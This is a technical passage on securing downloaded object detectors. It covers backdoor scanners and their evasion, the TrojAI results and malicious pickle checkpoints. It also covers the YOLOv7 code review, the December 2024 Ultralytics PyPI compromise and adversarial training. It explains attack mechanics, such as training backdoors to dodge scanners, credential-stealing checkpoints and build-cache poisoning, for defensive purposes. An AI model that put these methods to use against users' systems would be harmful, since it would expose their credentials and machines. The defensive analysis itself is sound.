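Checking a classifier with 80 labels for a trigger takes 80 searches, one per label. A detector with 80 classes has 6,320 possible pairs of an original class and the class a trigger changes it to, not counting attacks that make objects vanish or appear. The trigger may have to sit on the object or next to it, or it may work anywhere in the scene, and its size may matter. It is also unclear which outputs to watch, because a trigger may change one box or all of them, and Faster R-CNN evaluates around 17,100 candidate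 regions per image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that scanners such as Neural Cleanse take an average of 50 hours per detector.

Even clean detectors have weaknesses that adversarial patches exploit, so a search can find a pattern that fools a clean detector more than half the time. The patterns it reconstructs from real backdoors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a backdoored detector from a clean one.

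### Reconstructing the trigger

Django and ODSCAN adapt this search, called trigger inversion, to detectors. Django uses Gaussian weighting to focus the search on some boxes more than others. Both methods need the detector's weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues write in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) that both also need training data, although a few clean images are enough for ODSCAN.

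ODSCAN first uses those images to narrow the class pairs down to a few likely ones. For each pair, it pastes a polygon on or near objects of the first class and adjusts the polygon's shape and colours to turn boxes into the second class, $c_t$. In simplified form, it minimizes

$$-\sum_x\sum_{j\in S}\log\hat p_j\big(c_t\mid(1-m)\otimes x+m\otimes p\big)$$

where $m$ marks the area of the polygon, $p$ holds its colours and $\hat p_j$ is the class probability for box $j$. The set $S$ starts with all the boxes. After a few steps, ODSCAN keeps only those whose confidence in $c_t$ stands out, which saves most of the computation. It raises an alarm if the finished pattern has both a high success rate and high box confidence.

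ODSCAN reports an average accuracy of 94% on 304 clean and 290 backdoored detectors, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from classification. A scan takes a few hundred seconds.

The restriction to polygons makes sense for triggers that someone has to stick on a real object, but it excludes patterns spread across the whole image, such as AnywhereDoor's. Attackers can also train a model to evade this type of scanner. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, which makes the model's output change more slowly around triggered inputs, so gradient steps no longer lead to the trigger. They present it for neural networks in general and give no results for detectors.

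### The TrojAI rounds

A larger test comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained clean and backdoored models and ran the entrants' scanners on models the entrants could not see. Each scanner had ten minutes per model.

Two rounds of NIST's challenge covered object detectors. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the round 10 test set contained 144 detectors trained on COCO, half of them backdoored. Round 13 was harder. It tested scanners on 192 SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR models, which NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes as trained on aerial photographs or on invented traffic signs pasted into road scenes. The triggers could relabel, delete or move boxes, or add false ones, and they affected either one object or every object of a class.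 Some worked only in the right colour, shape, texture or position. NIST also inserted triggers in the wrong configuration, which had no effect, so a rough reconstruction of the pattern might not activate the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues give results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5. ODSCAN scored 0.951 in round 10, just behind a customized version of itself, and won round 13 with 0.926. Reese and colleagues put its lead over the runner-up there at 21.4%, which means the runner-up scored about 0.71 if the lead is in percentage points, or 0.76 if it is relative to the runner-up's score.

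An AUC does not tell a user how many false alarms to expect. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a scanner set to catch 90% of backdoors has a false-alarm rate of

$$\Phi\left(1.28-\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.96, the best in round 10, gives about 12% false alarms, and the 0.93 of round 13 gives about 21%. These are rough conversions, but they show that even the winning scanners would wrongly accuse many clean models.

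NIST also gave entrants 144 development models in round 10 and 128 in round 13, made in the same way as the hidden ones, so they could tune their alarm thresholds. A team checking one downloaded checkpoint has no such collection for its type of detector.

### Signals on clean images

Module inconsistency analysis (MIA), a 2024 method, checks two-stage detectors for backdoors without searching for a trigger. It measures how much the region proposal network and the classification head disagree about each region and raises an alarm if the average disagreement exceeds a threshold. A backdoor in only one of the two parts should make them disagree more often. MIA can't check YOLO, SSD or DETR because they have no region proposals.

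DistScan, published in August 2026 by Wang and colleagues, works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. It uses the predictions a detector makes before non-maximum suppression. A clean detector's predictions roughly follow the class frequencies of its training data. Poisoned training shifts the predictions, even on images without a trigger. For example, an attack that relabels everything as "person" makes the detector predict "person" too often.

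DistScan runs the detector on clean images, keeps every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.0005 and calculates the share of each class, $\hat B_c$. It then compares these shares with the training shares $\hat R_c$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D=\frac12\sum_c\hat B_c\ln\frac{\hat B_c}{M_c}+\frac12\sum_c\hat R_c\ln\frac{\hat R_c}{M_c},\qquad M_c=\frac{\hat B_c+\hat R_c}{2}$$

It raises an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose that people make up 30% of the objects in the training data and all other classes make up 70%. If people make up 32% of a detector's predictions, the divergence is about 0.0002. If they make up 50%, it is 0.021, about 90 times as much.

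For Faster R-CNN, the images are crops of single objects because its classification head learns from regions rather than whole scenes. Ten crops per class makes 800 for COCO, so a scan should take about a minute on a graphics card.

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on 288 models, 216 of them backdoored. The three attacks, which all affect the whole scene, are the two versions of Detector Collapse (Sponge and Blinding) and BadDet's relabelling of every object. Each cell gives the percentage of 18 backdoored models that the method caught, then the percentage of 18 clean models that it wrongly flagged.

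| Attack, dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN | ODSCAN, either detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, VOC | 100 / 0 | 94 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sponge, COCO | 100 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Blinding, VOC | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Blinding, COCO | 100 / 6 | 89 / 0 | 56 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Relabel all, VOC | 100 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 89 / 17 | 0 / 0 |
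| Relabel all, COCO | 83 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 83 / 67 | 0 / 0 |

ODSCAN classified every model as clean. It searches for a trigger that turns one particular class into another, but Blinding and the relabelling attack affect all classes, and Sponge has no target class. Wang and colleagues add that it assumes a patch of one solid colour, so it can't reconstruct a chessboard pattern. Raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 didn't help. Relying on ODSCAN alone is therefore risky, though this result doesn't contradict the TrojAI results, where the backdoors suited its design better.

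MIA's AUC on Sponge is 0.00, so it ranked every backdoored model as less suspicious than every clean one. The two modules' outputs were unusually consistent in the backdoored models because the attack corrupts both modules. Reversing the alarm rule would detect Sponge perfectly, but it would ruin the results on Blinding, and a user doesn't know which attack to expect.

### How far to trust DistScan's results

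DistScan caught 204 of the 216 backdoored models with almost no false alarms, but these figures overstate its performance because Wang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same models they then scored. They appear to have done this separately for each attack, since the false-alarm rate for YOLOv5 on COCO changes between attacks although the clean models stay the same. They also describe a way to set the threshold from clean models alone, which a user would need. Zero false alarms among 18 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%.

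The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, raising the confidence cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%, and so did using whole images instead of crops. Guessing would score 50%. The test pool included only backdoors strong enough to cut mAP below 5% on triggered images, and weaker ones might shift the class shares less.

A further test on 360 models added YOLOv8, DETR and BadDet's attacks on single objects. DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN and 0.73 for MIA, though the MIA figure presumably covers only Faster R-CNN. DistScan's result is well above chance but far below the near-perfect results in the table.

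DistScan requires the training class counts. These are public for COCO, but for a custom dataset they usually come from whoever published the checkpoint. A malicious uploader could publish counts that match the backdoored model's predictions.

### Checking each image as it arrives

Some defences leave the model unchanged and look for triggers in incoming images. Customers of a hosted detector, who can't inspect the weights, can use these too. Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues proposed along with BadDet, overlays features from clean images on each detected object and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. It needs details of the attack that a defender would not normally have.

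TRACE, by Zhang and colleagues, needs no such details and uses only the detector's output. The first of its two tests blends each image faintly with about 30 backgrounds. The detector's confidence in a real object varies with the background, but its confidence in a trigger that it mistakes for a person stays steady, so unusually low variation is suspicious. Stop signs also get steady scores because they all look alike, so TRACE excludes objects that closely resemble a reference picture of their class.

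The second test is for triggers that make objects vanish, since a vanished object leaves no box to examine. TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the image. On a clean image, the detector finds the sign at almost every position. Near a trigger, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply, and when the sign covers the trigger, hidden objects may reappear. TRACE combines the results of both tests into one score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

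On COCO, averaged over seven attacks, TRACE's AUC was 0.90 for YOLOv5, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. Detector Cleanse scored between 0.63 and 0.66. TeCo and SCALE-UP, two checks from image classification that alter all pixels in the same way, scored between 0.46 and 0.60, which is close to chance. Zhang and colleagues report 42 backdoored models in one place and 63 in another.

They also tested an attacker who knows about TRACE and trains the backdoor to behave normally under both tests. Their results for vanishing objects suggest that such an attacker can evade TRACE. With a moderate penalty, TRACE's AUC fell to 0.58, while the attack still succeeded 75% of the time, down from 89% with a very light penalty. They conclude that TRACE resists this attacker because evading it weakens the attack, but many attackers would accept that loss.

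Running time is the other obstacle, because TRACE's recommended settings need about 80 extra detector runs per image. On the Jetson Orin NX, where YOLOv5s takes 19 ms, that adds 1.5 seconds. A camera that processes ten images per second also handles 864,000 a day, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 8,640 false alarms daily. TRACE is therefore better suited to a service that checks occasional uploads.

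Rejecting a suspicious image leaves the system with no bounding boxes for it. *ODPure* (2026) instead tries to clean the image and pass it on, which would be better for a vehicle than having no detections for that image.

### What an alarm or a clean scan means

Test pools contain a far higher share of backdoored models than a user is likely to meet, so alarms look more reliable in tests than they would be in practice. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoors and gives false alarms on 10% of clean models, which is roughly the performance of the best scanner in TrojAI's round 10. Suppose also that 1% of public checkpoints are backdoored, although the true share is unknown.

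Out of 10,000 checkpoints, 100 are backdoored and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged checkpoint is backdoored is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}=\frac{90}{1080}\approx8\%$$

About eleven of every twelve alarms are therefore false. If a second scanner with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the probability of a backdoor would rise to 45%. This assumes that the two scanners make mistakes independently, which is optimistic.

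A clean result is more reassuring, but mostly because few checkpoints were backdoored to begin with. Of the 8,920 checkpoints the scanner clears, 10 are backdoored, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.11%. The 0.11% depends on which types of backdoor are in circulation. If half of the backdoored checkpoints carried a scene-wide attack that the scanner always misses, the risk after a clean scan would be 0.61%.

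A clean scan is therefore some evidence that the checkpoint does not contain the kinds of backdoor that researchers have tested the scanner on in similar detectors. It gives almost no information about other kinds, and it does not rule out malicious code in the file or attacks with adversarial patches.

### Removing a backdoor

Fewer tools exist for removal. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues knew of only one removal method designed for detectors. It needs only clean data, but it works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. The team tested their own BadDet+ backdoor against fine-tuning defences, including FT-SAM, which is designed to erase backdoors. They chose fine-tuning because it can run on both convolutional and transformer detectors. In most cases, the trigger still worked on many of the traffic signs after fine-tuning.

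Pruning deletes weights or neurons that seem to serve the backdoor more than the normal task. Dunnett and colleagues left it out because existing methods are built for convolutional classifiers and would need substantial reworking for detectors. The clearest figures on how much pruning harms a model therefore come from classifiers. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers in which simple pruning left the trigger working on 24% of images. After pruning, accuracy on clean images was 71% for backdoored models and only 51% for models that had never had a backdoor. When eleven in twelve alarms are false, a team that pruned every flagged model would mostly damage clean ones.

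A second method in that test corrects the classifier's internal values while the classifier runs. It lowered the attack success rate to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96% to 98%, but it first had to learn from 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored. The public TrojAI detectors might make a similar method possible for object detection. The classifier results don't show how much mAP a detector would lose. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved even for the models they studied.

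A team can use its own test images to measure how much a removal method lowers clean mAP, but it can't measure the remaining attack success rate without knowing the trigger. It could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the detector and test the method on that. Success would be only limited evidence that the method removes the original backdoor, which may be more durable.

Retraining from a trusted backbone avoids this difficulty. The team discards all the suspect weights, takes a backbone from a publisher it trusts and trains a new detector on images it controls. This removes the old backdoor, though a poisoned dataset or backbone would introduce a new one. The team also has to do the labelling and computing that the download was supposed to save, and will probably lose some mAP if it has fewer images than the original publisher.

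If the suspect file is a copy or conversion of a well-known detector, it takes less work to download the original from its publisher and check the file's cryptographic fingerprint. False alarms then matter much less, because replacing a clean copy takes only a few minutes.

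## Malicious code in model files, configuration files and packages

A backdoor scanner has to load a detector before examining it, and loading the file can run an attacker's code. That code runs with the user's permissions, so it can copy files and passwords while the detector keeps finding cars and people as usual.

### Why a checkpoint can run code

PyTorch, the library that runs most of these detectors, traditionally saves checkpoints with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine. Most of them place a number, text or a list in memory, but Trail of Bits points out that two, GLOBAL and REDUCE, can run any Python code. GLOBAL fetches a function or class by name, and REDUCE calls it with values from the file.

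Harmless checkpoints also contain instructions that fetch functions during loading, because many store a complete Python object for the model as well as its weights. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) examined Ultralytics checkpoints that fetch a function belonging to the detection head. A malicious checkpoint would instead fetch a function that runs system commands. In Trail of Bits' full report, *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review*, Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) describe a file that sends the victim's credentials to the attacker and then loads the model correctly, so the victim notices nothing.

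Safetensors files contain no instructions. They start with a table that gives each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest is raw numbers. A first layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels, for example, has 1,728 weights, which take up 6,912 bytes as 32-bit numbers. The loader copies those bytes into memory and does nothing else with them. But the file doesn't contain the model's structure, so the program has to build the network from its own code and a configuration file, both of which have to be safe as well.

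Detector libraries use different file formats. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs DETR and Grounding DINO, uses safetensors by default, according to Pyrastra's blog post *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*. Ultralytics still uses pickle for its .pt files. Its 2026 release notes, reposted as *pypi ultralytics 8.4.16*, describe a fix for errors in unpickling file paths from .pt weights on a different operating system, which shows that these files can contain more than plain numbers.

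### PyTorch's safer loader and its gaps

PyTorch also has a restricted loader, which users turn on with the `weights_only` setting. It accepts only arrays, basic Python types and classes the user has explicitly allowed. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that this loader would become the default from version 2.6. The announcement cites a case at ByteDance, where an intern attacked large training runs partly by inserting malicious code into checkpoints.

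The new default doesn't work well with older detectors. YOLOv7's loading function doesn't specify the setting, so on PyTorch 2.6 or later it uses the restricted loader. That loader should reject a standard YOLOv7 checkpoint, because the file contains a whole model object. The user's quickest fix is to turn the protection off. A library can also turn it off in its own code without the user noticing, and the setting doesn't apply if the library opens a file with Python's own pickle module. A recent PyTorch version is therefore not enough to show that loading is safe, and a team also has to check how its detector library loads files.

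Researchers have also found flaws in the restricted loader. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker could run code through a checkpoint even with `weights_only` on. PyTorch 2.6 fixed this. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a second flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that lets a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed it, but people who install PyTorch through their operating system may wait longer for the fix. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the distribution's PyTorch packages as vulnerable, including version 1.13.1, which also predates the safer default.

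Other file types may have the same problem. *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* (ez-lbz, March 2026) reports that PyTorch's loader for exported .pt2 models can fall back to unrestricted pickle. This is one user's submission to a vulnerability database and needs confirmation, but teams shouldn't assume that exported files are harmless. Conversion tools also open pickle files. A pull request shown on SemanticDiff adds the restricted setting to two scripts in ONNX Runtime, a program that runs exported models. Both scripts are for language models, so the change does little for detectors.

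### What scanners on model hubs can find

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with scanners such as Picklescan and Guardian, which look for suspicious instructions without running the file. Both flagged several Ultralytics models, but Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms. The scanners had flagged `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly, but the Ultralytics files used it only to fetch the detection head's normal processing function.

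False alarms on such popular files are a problem because users learn to ignore the warnings. A scanner that works from a list of dangerous functions will also miss any that aren't on the list. Trail of Bits publishes fickling, a tool for inspecting a pickle file's instructions directly, which is more reliable if the analyst knows what a normal checkpoint of that type contains. None of these tools can detect a backdoor in the weights.

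### The YOLOv7 review

Trail of Bits reviewed YOLOv7 in mid-2023. Two consultants first worked out how someone might attack a system built on it, and two others then searched the code for flaws, with two engineer-weeks for each stage. Crighton and colleagues list twelve issues, five of them high-severity. The summary in the company's blog post gives eleven vulnerabilities, perhaps because one of the twelve issues is only that the project has no software tests.

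| Issue | What the attacker needs to control | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle checkpoints | A checkpoint | High |
| Configuration text run as code | A model configuration file | High |
| The same text inside a checkpoint | A checkpoint | High |
| Shell commands built from folder and branch names | A folder or branch name | High |
| Shell commands built from settings and dataset files | A command-line setting or dataset file | High |
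| Images that crash the server client | A submitted image | Medium |
| Exported model differs from the original | The published model | Medium |
| Archives from any address | A dataset file | Low |
| Training images sent unencrypted | The user's network | Low |
| Faulty check for YouTube addresses | A video link | Low |
| Crash at some image sizes after tracing | The image-size setting | Low |
| No software tests | – | Informational |

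The configuration file gives the type and settings of each layer, and YOLOv7 passes these entries to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code. Normally the text is the name of a layer type, and running it returns the matching class. If an attacker replaces a layer's settings with a command, YOLOv7 runs the command when the user starts training. Someone who reads the file carefully could spot the change, but it is much harder to spot in a checkpoint, which contains its own copy of the configuration. YOLOv7 uses that copy if the user doesn't specify a separate file, and it runs the text in the same way.

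Dataset files can also be dangerous because they can include a download entry, which YOLOv7 uses if the images aren't already on the computer. If the entry is the web address of a zip file, YOLOv7 downloads and unpacks the file without checking its size, so an attacker could supply one that expands until it fills the disk. If the entry is anything else, YOLOv7 runs it as a system command. Both the training and testing scripts do this, so a team could run an attacker's code just by testing a detector on someone else's dataset.

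Crighton and colleagues rate all five high-severity issues as difficult to exploit because the attacker must first get a malicious file or input to the victim. That step is easy when the victim is a team that downloads checkpoints and configuration files from strangers.

### A traced model that behaves differently

YOLOv7's export code uses tracing, which runs the model once on an example input and records the operations. The recording contains only the path that this example took through the code. If a model applies one layer to bright images and another to dark ones, and the example was dark, the exported model will apply the second layer to every image. YOLOv7's code contains choices that depend on the input. PyTorch normally warns about them, but Crighton and colleagues found that YOLOv7 saves and reloads the model before tracing it, which loses the warnings.

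Trail of Bits showed that a model's outputs can differ after export, but did not build a malicious model that misbehaves only then. A team can compare the boxes from the original and exported models on its own test images. This would catch accidental differences, but probably not a branch that activates only on the attacker's images.

Crighton and colleagues recommend PyTorch's built-in trace checker and, in the longer term, the newer `torch.compile`. `torch.compile` mainly speeds up a model inside Python, so a team that needs a separate file for a phone or camera still has to export the model.

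### Whether YOLOv7's developers fixed the issues

Trail of Bits contacted YOLOv7's developers four times between May and July 2023 and got no reply. All the issues were still open when it published its findings that November, although it had proposed a fix for the configuration problem. A team can check its own copy for two of the worst problems in a few minutes by seeing whether `parse_model` in `models/yolo.py` still calls `eval` and whether `check_dataset` in `utils/general.py` still runs system commands. The check is worthwhile even if the main project has changed, because fixes don't reach forks automatically and YOLOv7 had about 3,500 forks in 2023.

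### The Ultralytics compromise of December 2024

The ultralytics package came from a well-known publisher, and users installed it with the normal command from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so they did nothing unusual. Ultralytics builds the package with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs.

One of those jobs ran whenever an outsider proposed a change to the code. According to *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), the written version of a conference talk, the job inserted the name of the outsider's branch into a system command, so an attacker could hide instructions in the name. Ultralytics had fixed this type of bug in August 2024, but it returned ten days after the security notice. The attacker used the bug to tamper with the build cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. When the publishing job next ran, it took the altered files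 from the cache and built them into the package.

This explains why the public source code looked clean. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), confirms that the malicious code was in the PyPI files but not in the GitHub repository.

| Version | Available (UTC) | How the attacker published it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December 20:51 to 5 December 09:15 | Poisoned build cache | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux and Mac computers |
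| 8.3.42 | 5 December 12:47 to 13:47 | Poisoned build cache | The same |
| 8.3.45 | From 7 December 01:41, for about 8 hours | PyPI token | Sent out environment variables and a list of files |
| 8.3.46 | From 7 December | PyPI token | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux computers |

The times for the first two versions come from PyPI's logs, reproduced in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024). The times for 8.3.45 come from *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (Snyk, 2024).

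The first two versions started the miner when a program created a YOLO model. The malicious code in the last two ran as soon as a program imported the package, even if the program never used a detector. Version 8.3.45 was probably the most harmful, because environment variables often hold passwords and access keys.

Users discovered the attack within hours. Some noticed their processors running at full load after the update, and one found that the PyPI package didn't match the code on GitHub. Google Colab banned others for suspected abuse because their notebooks were mining cryptocurrency. Ultralytics published version 8.3.42 about three and a half hours after PyPI removed the first infected version, but the same publishing process had infected it too. Glenn Jocher, Ultralytics' founder, then stopped automatic releases, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply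 chain attack*.

Versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 were clean, although OSV lists them as affected. The attacker returned about 36 hours after 8.3.42 was removed, using a PyPI token (a stored credential for uploading packages) that Ultralytics hadn't revoked.

### How many computers ran the code

The service that received the data stolen through 8.3.45 kept only the first 100 requests for each operating system, and Schulz and colleagues could read them. The first request from a Linux computer arrived within about two minutes of the release, and the Linux log was full 43 seconds later. Each infected run sent two requests, so the 100 requests came from about 50 runs, or one every 0.86 seconds.

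Schulz and colleagues describe the Linux requests as coming from 50 servers, but the requests came from only 24 IP addresses, so some may have come from the same machine. Nearly half of all logged requests came from GitHub Actions jobs. These automated jobs often install the newest version of a package without anyone deciding to upgrade, and they may hold the credentials for publishing other software.

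Nobody knows the total number of victims. The logs cover less than two minutes of an attack that lasted for hours, and no similar logs exist for the other three versions.

### What the signed build records showed

Ultralytics used PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces a stored token with a short-lived credential issued to one particular job. The job also produced attestations, signed records of the job and source version that a package came from. Jocher's advisory described the incident as a sophisticated attack that bypassed this signing. Gooding reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, who analysed the attack, disagreed on both points, noting that the attestations were valid and that the attacker had used a ready-made script for a publicly known weakness.

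The evidence supports Woodruff. The signatures correctly recorded that Ultralytics' own job had built the first two versions, but they couldn't show that someone had altered the files the job used. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the records helped investigators by showing that the attacker had either changed the source code or interfered with the build. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* says instead that the attacker's first two uploads used a stored token, but PyPI's account is more reliable on this point because it uses PyPI's own records.

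The last two versions had no attestations and no matching activity on GitHub. A program that required an attestation for every ultralytics release could have rejected them automatically.

Ultralytics afterwards split its publishing process into separate checking, building and uploading stages, according to the release notes in *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*. The company's current security policy lists automated code scanning, a private channel for reporting vulnerabilities and an ISO security certification. It includes no advice on loading checkpoints from other people.

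### Similar attacks in 2026

Attackers have since used similar methods on other Python packages. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* lists five incidents between March and May 2026 that ended with malicious uploads to PyPI. None involved a detector library, but one affected lightning, a framework for training PyTorch models, including detectors. The attacker had obtained an old upload token, and Trusted Publishing would have prevented the attack.

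It did not help in the May attack on mistralai and guardrails-ai, which closely resembled the first stage of the Ultralytics compromise. The attacker poisoned a build cache, and the altered code then stole the short-lived credential from the publishing job's memory.

The same analysis scanned the automated jobs of Python projects on GitHub and found 1,348 projects with both weaknesses that this method needs. An attacker could exploit at most that many, because the scan couldn't detect protections that maintainers had set elsewhere. Still, a team that installs a detector also installs dozens of other packages, any of which could come from one of those projects.

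### Which controls would have helped

Pinning means recording the exact version and hash (the cryptographic fingerprint) of each file and refusing anything else. Isolated loading here means running the detector with no internet access and no stored credentials. The last column of the table covers weights and datasets that a detector library downloads automatically.

| Case | Pinned hashes | Attestation check | Isolated loading | No automatic downloads |
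|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious checkpoint | Help if a trusted publisher supplies the hash | Does not apply | Limits the damage | Helps if the library would have fetched it |
| YOLOv7 configuration file | Help if someone has read the file | Does not apply | Limits the damage | No effect |
| YOLOv7 dataset file | Help if someone has read the file | Does not apply | Limits the damage | Stops it |
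| ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Stop it | No effect | Stops the miner | No effect |
| ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Stop it | Stops it | Stops the theft and the miner | No effect |
| lightning | Stop it | Probably no effect | Limits the damage | No effect |
| mistralai and guardrails-ai | Stop it | Probably no effect | Limits the damage | No effect |

Pinning would have protected anyone who had already recorded an earlier version of ultralytics, but not a team that upgraded on the evening of 4 December and recorded the hash of the malicious file. Waiting a week before adopting new releases would have avoided all four malicious versions, since each was removed sooner than that. Waiting also delays security fixes. A team that pins PyTorch and never upgrades keeps the flaws in the restricted loader, so it needs a way to make exceptions for urgent fixes.

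Attestation checks are useful only if publishers provide attestations. In December 2024, 9% of the 360 most-downloaded PyPI packages had them for their latest release, according to Gooding. If a project has never published any, as was probably the case for lightning, a release without one doesn't stand out.

Isolated loading is the most broadly useful of these controls because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. It would have stopped the Ultralytics miners, which all had to be downloaded first. Many teams leave internet access on so that the library can fetch weights automatically, but they can instead download the weights once, check their hash and store them locally.

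The same approach works for a checkpoint that exists only as a pickle file. A team can open it in a disposable, isolated environment, save the weights as safetensors and keep only the new file. The team then deletes the environment, along with any malicious code from the old file. The conversion does not remove any backdoor in the weights, and the team still needs detector code and a configuration file from a source it trusts.

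## How much hardening a pre-trained detector helps

Safe file formats and isolated loading leave a detector as easy to fool as before. A team can harden the detector by training it on attacked images, or filter adversarial patches out of its input images. Hardened versions of three common detectors keep just over half of their mAP under white-box attacks that reduce the ordinary versions' mAP to almost zero. On clean images, the hardened versions score about a fifth lower than the ordinary ones.

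### Why adversarial training costs more for detectors

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that work well even under the worst perturbation within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation $\delta$, which PGD approximates using the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Each weight update makes the old perturbations out of date, so training has to compute new ones for each batch. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly ten times as long.

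Each of those steps also takes more computation on a detector. Image classifiers typically take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while detectors trained on COCO often take images of 800 by 1,333, which have 21 times as many pixels. Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training, but COCO has only 118,287 training images, less than a tenth as many as ImageNet. And because a detector has several losses, researchers must choose which one the simulated attacker should increase. The defence MTD uses the larger of the class loss and the box loss for each object, while CWAT weights the objects to correct for classes that appear more often.

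*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) avoids most of the extra time with a shortcut called FreeAT, which uses a single backward pass to get the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, then updates both at once. It repeats each batch four times so the perturbation can build up, and makes a quarter as many passes through the dataset to compensate. Training a Faster R-CNN this way on PASCAL VOC took about a tenth as long as the full ten-step method, and the detector scored 32.2 under attack, compared with 32.4 for the full method.

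The number of repeats also affects the balance between accuracy and robustness. With two repeats, the detector scored 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under attack. With four, it scored 69.7 and 32.2. Six repeats made both scores worse.

### Earlier defences under a better attack

Before proposing their own method, Li and colleagues re-tested three published defences. The original papers had used PGD with a step as large as the whole budget, which is a crude search. Li and colleagues instead used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and computed every attack using the hardened detector's own weights.

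One defence, AARD, gave no protection when retested. An SSD defended with AARD had a reported score of 41.5 under attack. With the original code and checkpoint and only the step size changed, it scored 0.7, less than the 1.3 of an SSD with no defence. The AARD component that tells attacked images from clean ones recognizes only large perturbations.

MTD and CWAT held up better but did not outperform plain adversarial training, which raises the ordinary detection loss. The table shows mAP for Faster R-CNN on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The last three columns give mAP under separate attacks on the class loss, the box loss and both together.

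| Training | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Plain adversarial training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Plain, with a hardened backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

### Starting from a hardened backbone

The last row uses Li and colleagues' recipe, which changes the backbone's initial weights but not the detector's structure. They start with a ResNet-50 that other researchers had already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier, then adversarially train the whole detector, with a learning rate for the backbone one tenth of that for the other parts. The usual method starts with a backbone trained on clean ImageNet pictures and begins adversarial training only when the detector is complete.

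This gains 11 points on clean images and 13 under the class attack. A detector trained from an ordinary backbone was still far less robust, even after ten times as much adversarial training.

The low learning rate is important. When Li and colleagues trained the hardened backbone at the full rate with the same optimizer, the score under attack fell from 32.2 to 21.2, barely above the 20.0 from an ordinary backbone. Freezing the hardened backbone gave 30.0. A team that starts from hardened weights can therefore lose most of the benefit by fine-tuning at too high a learning rate. All of these variants used attacked images in the detection stage, so it is unclear how much robustness would remain after fine-tuning on clean images.

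Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. Each cell gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under the class attack. DN-DETR is a variant of DETR that trains faster, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone about the same size as ResNet-50.

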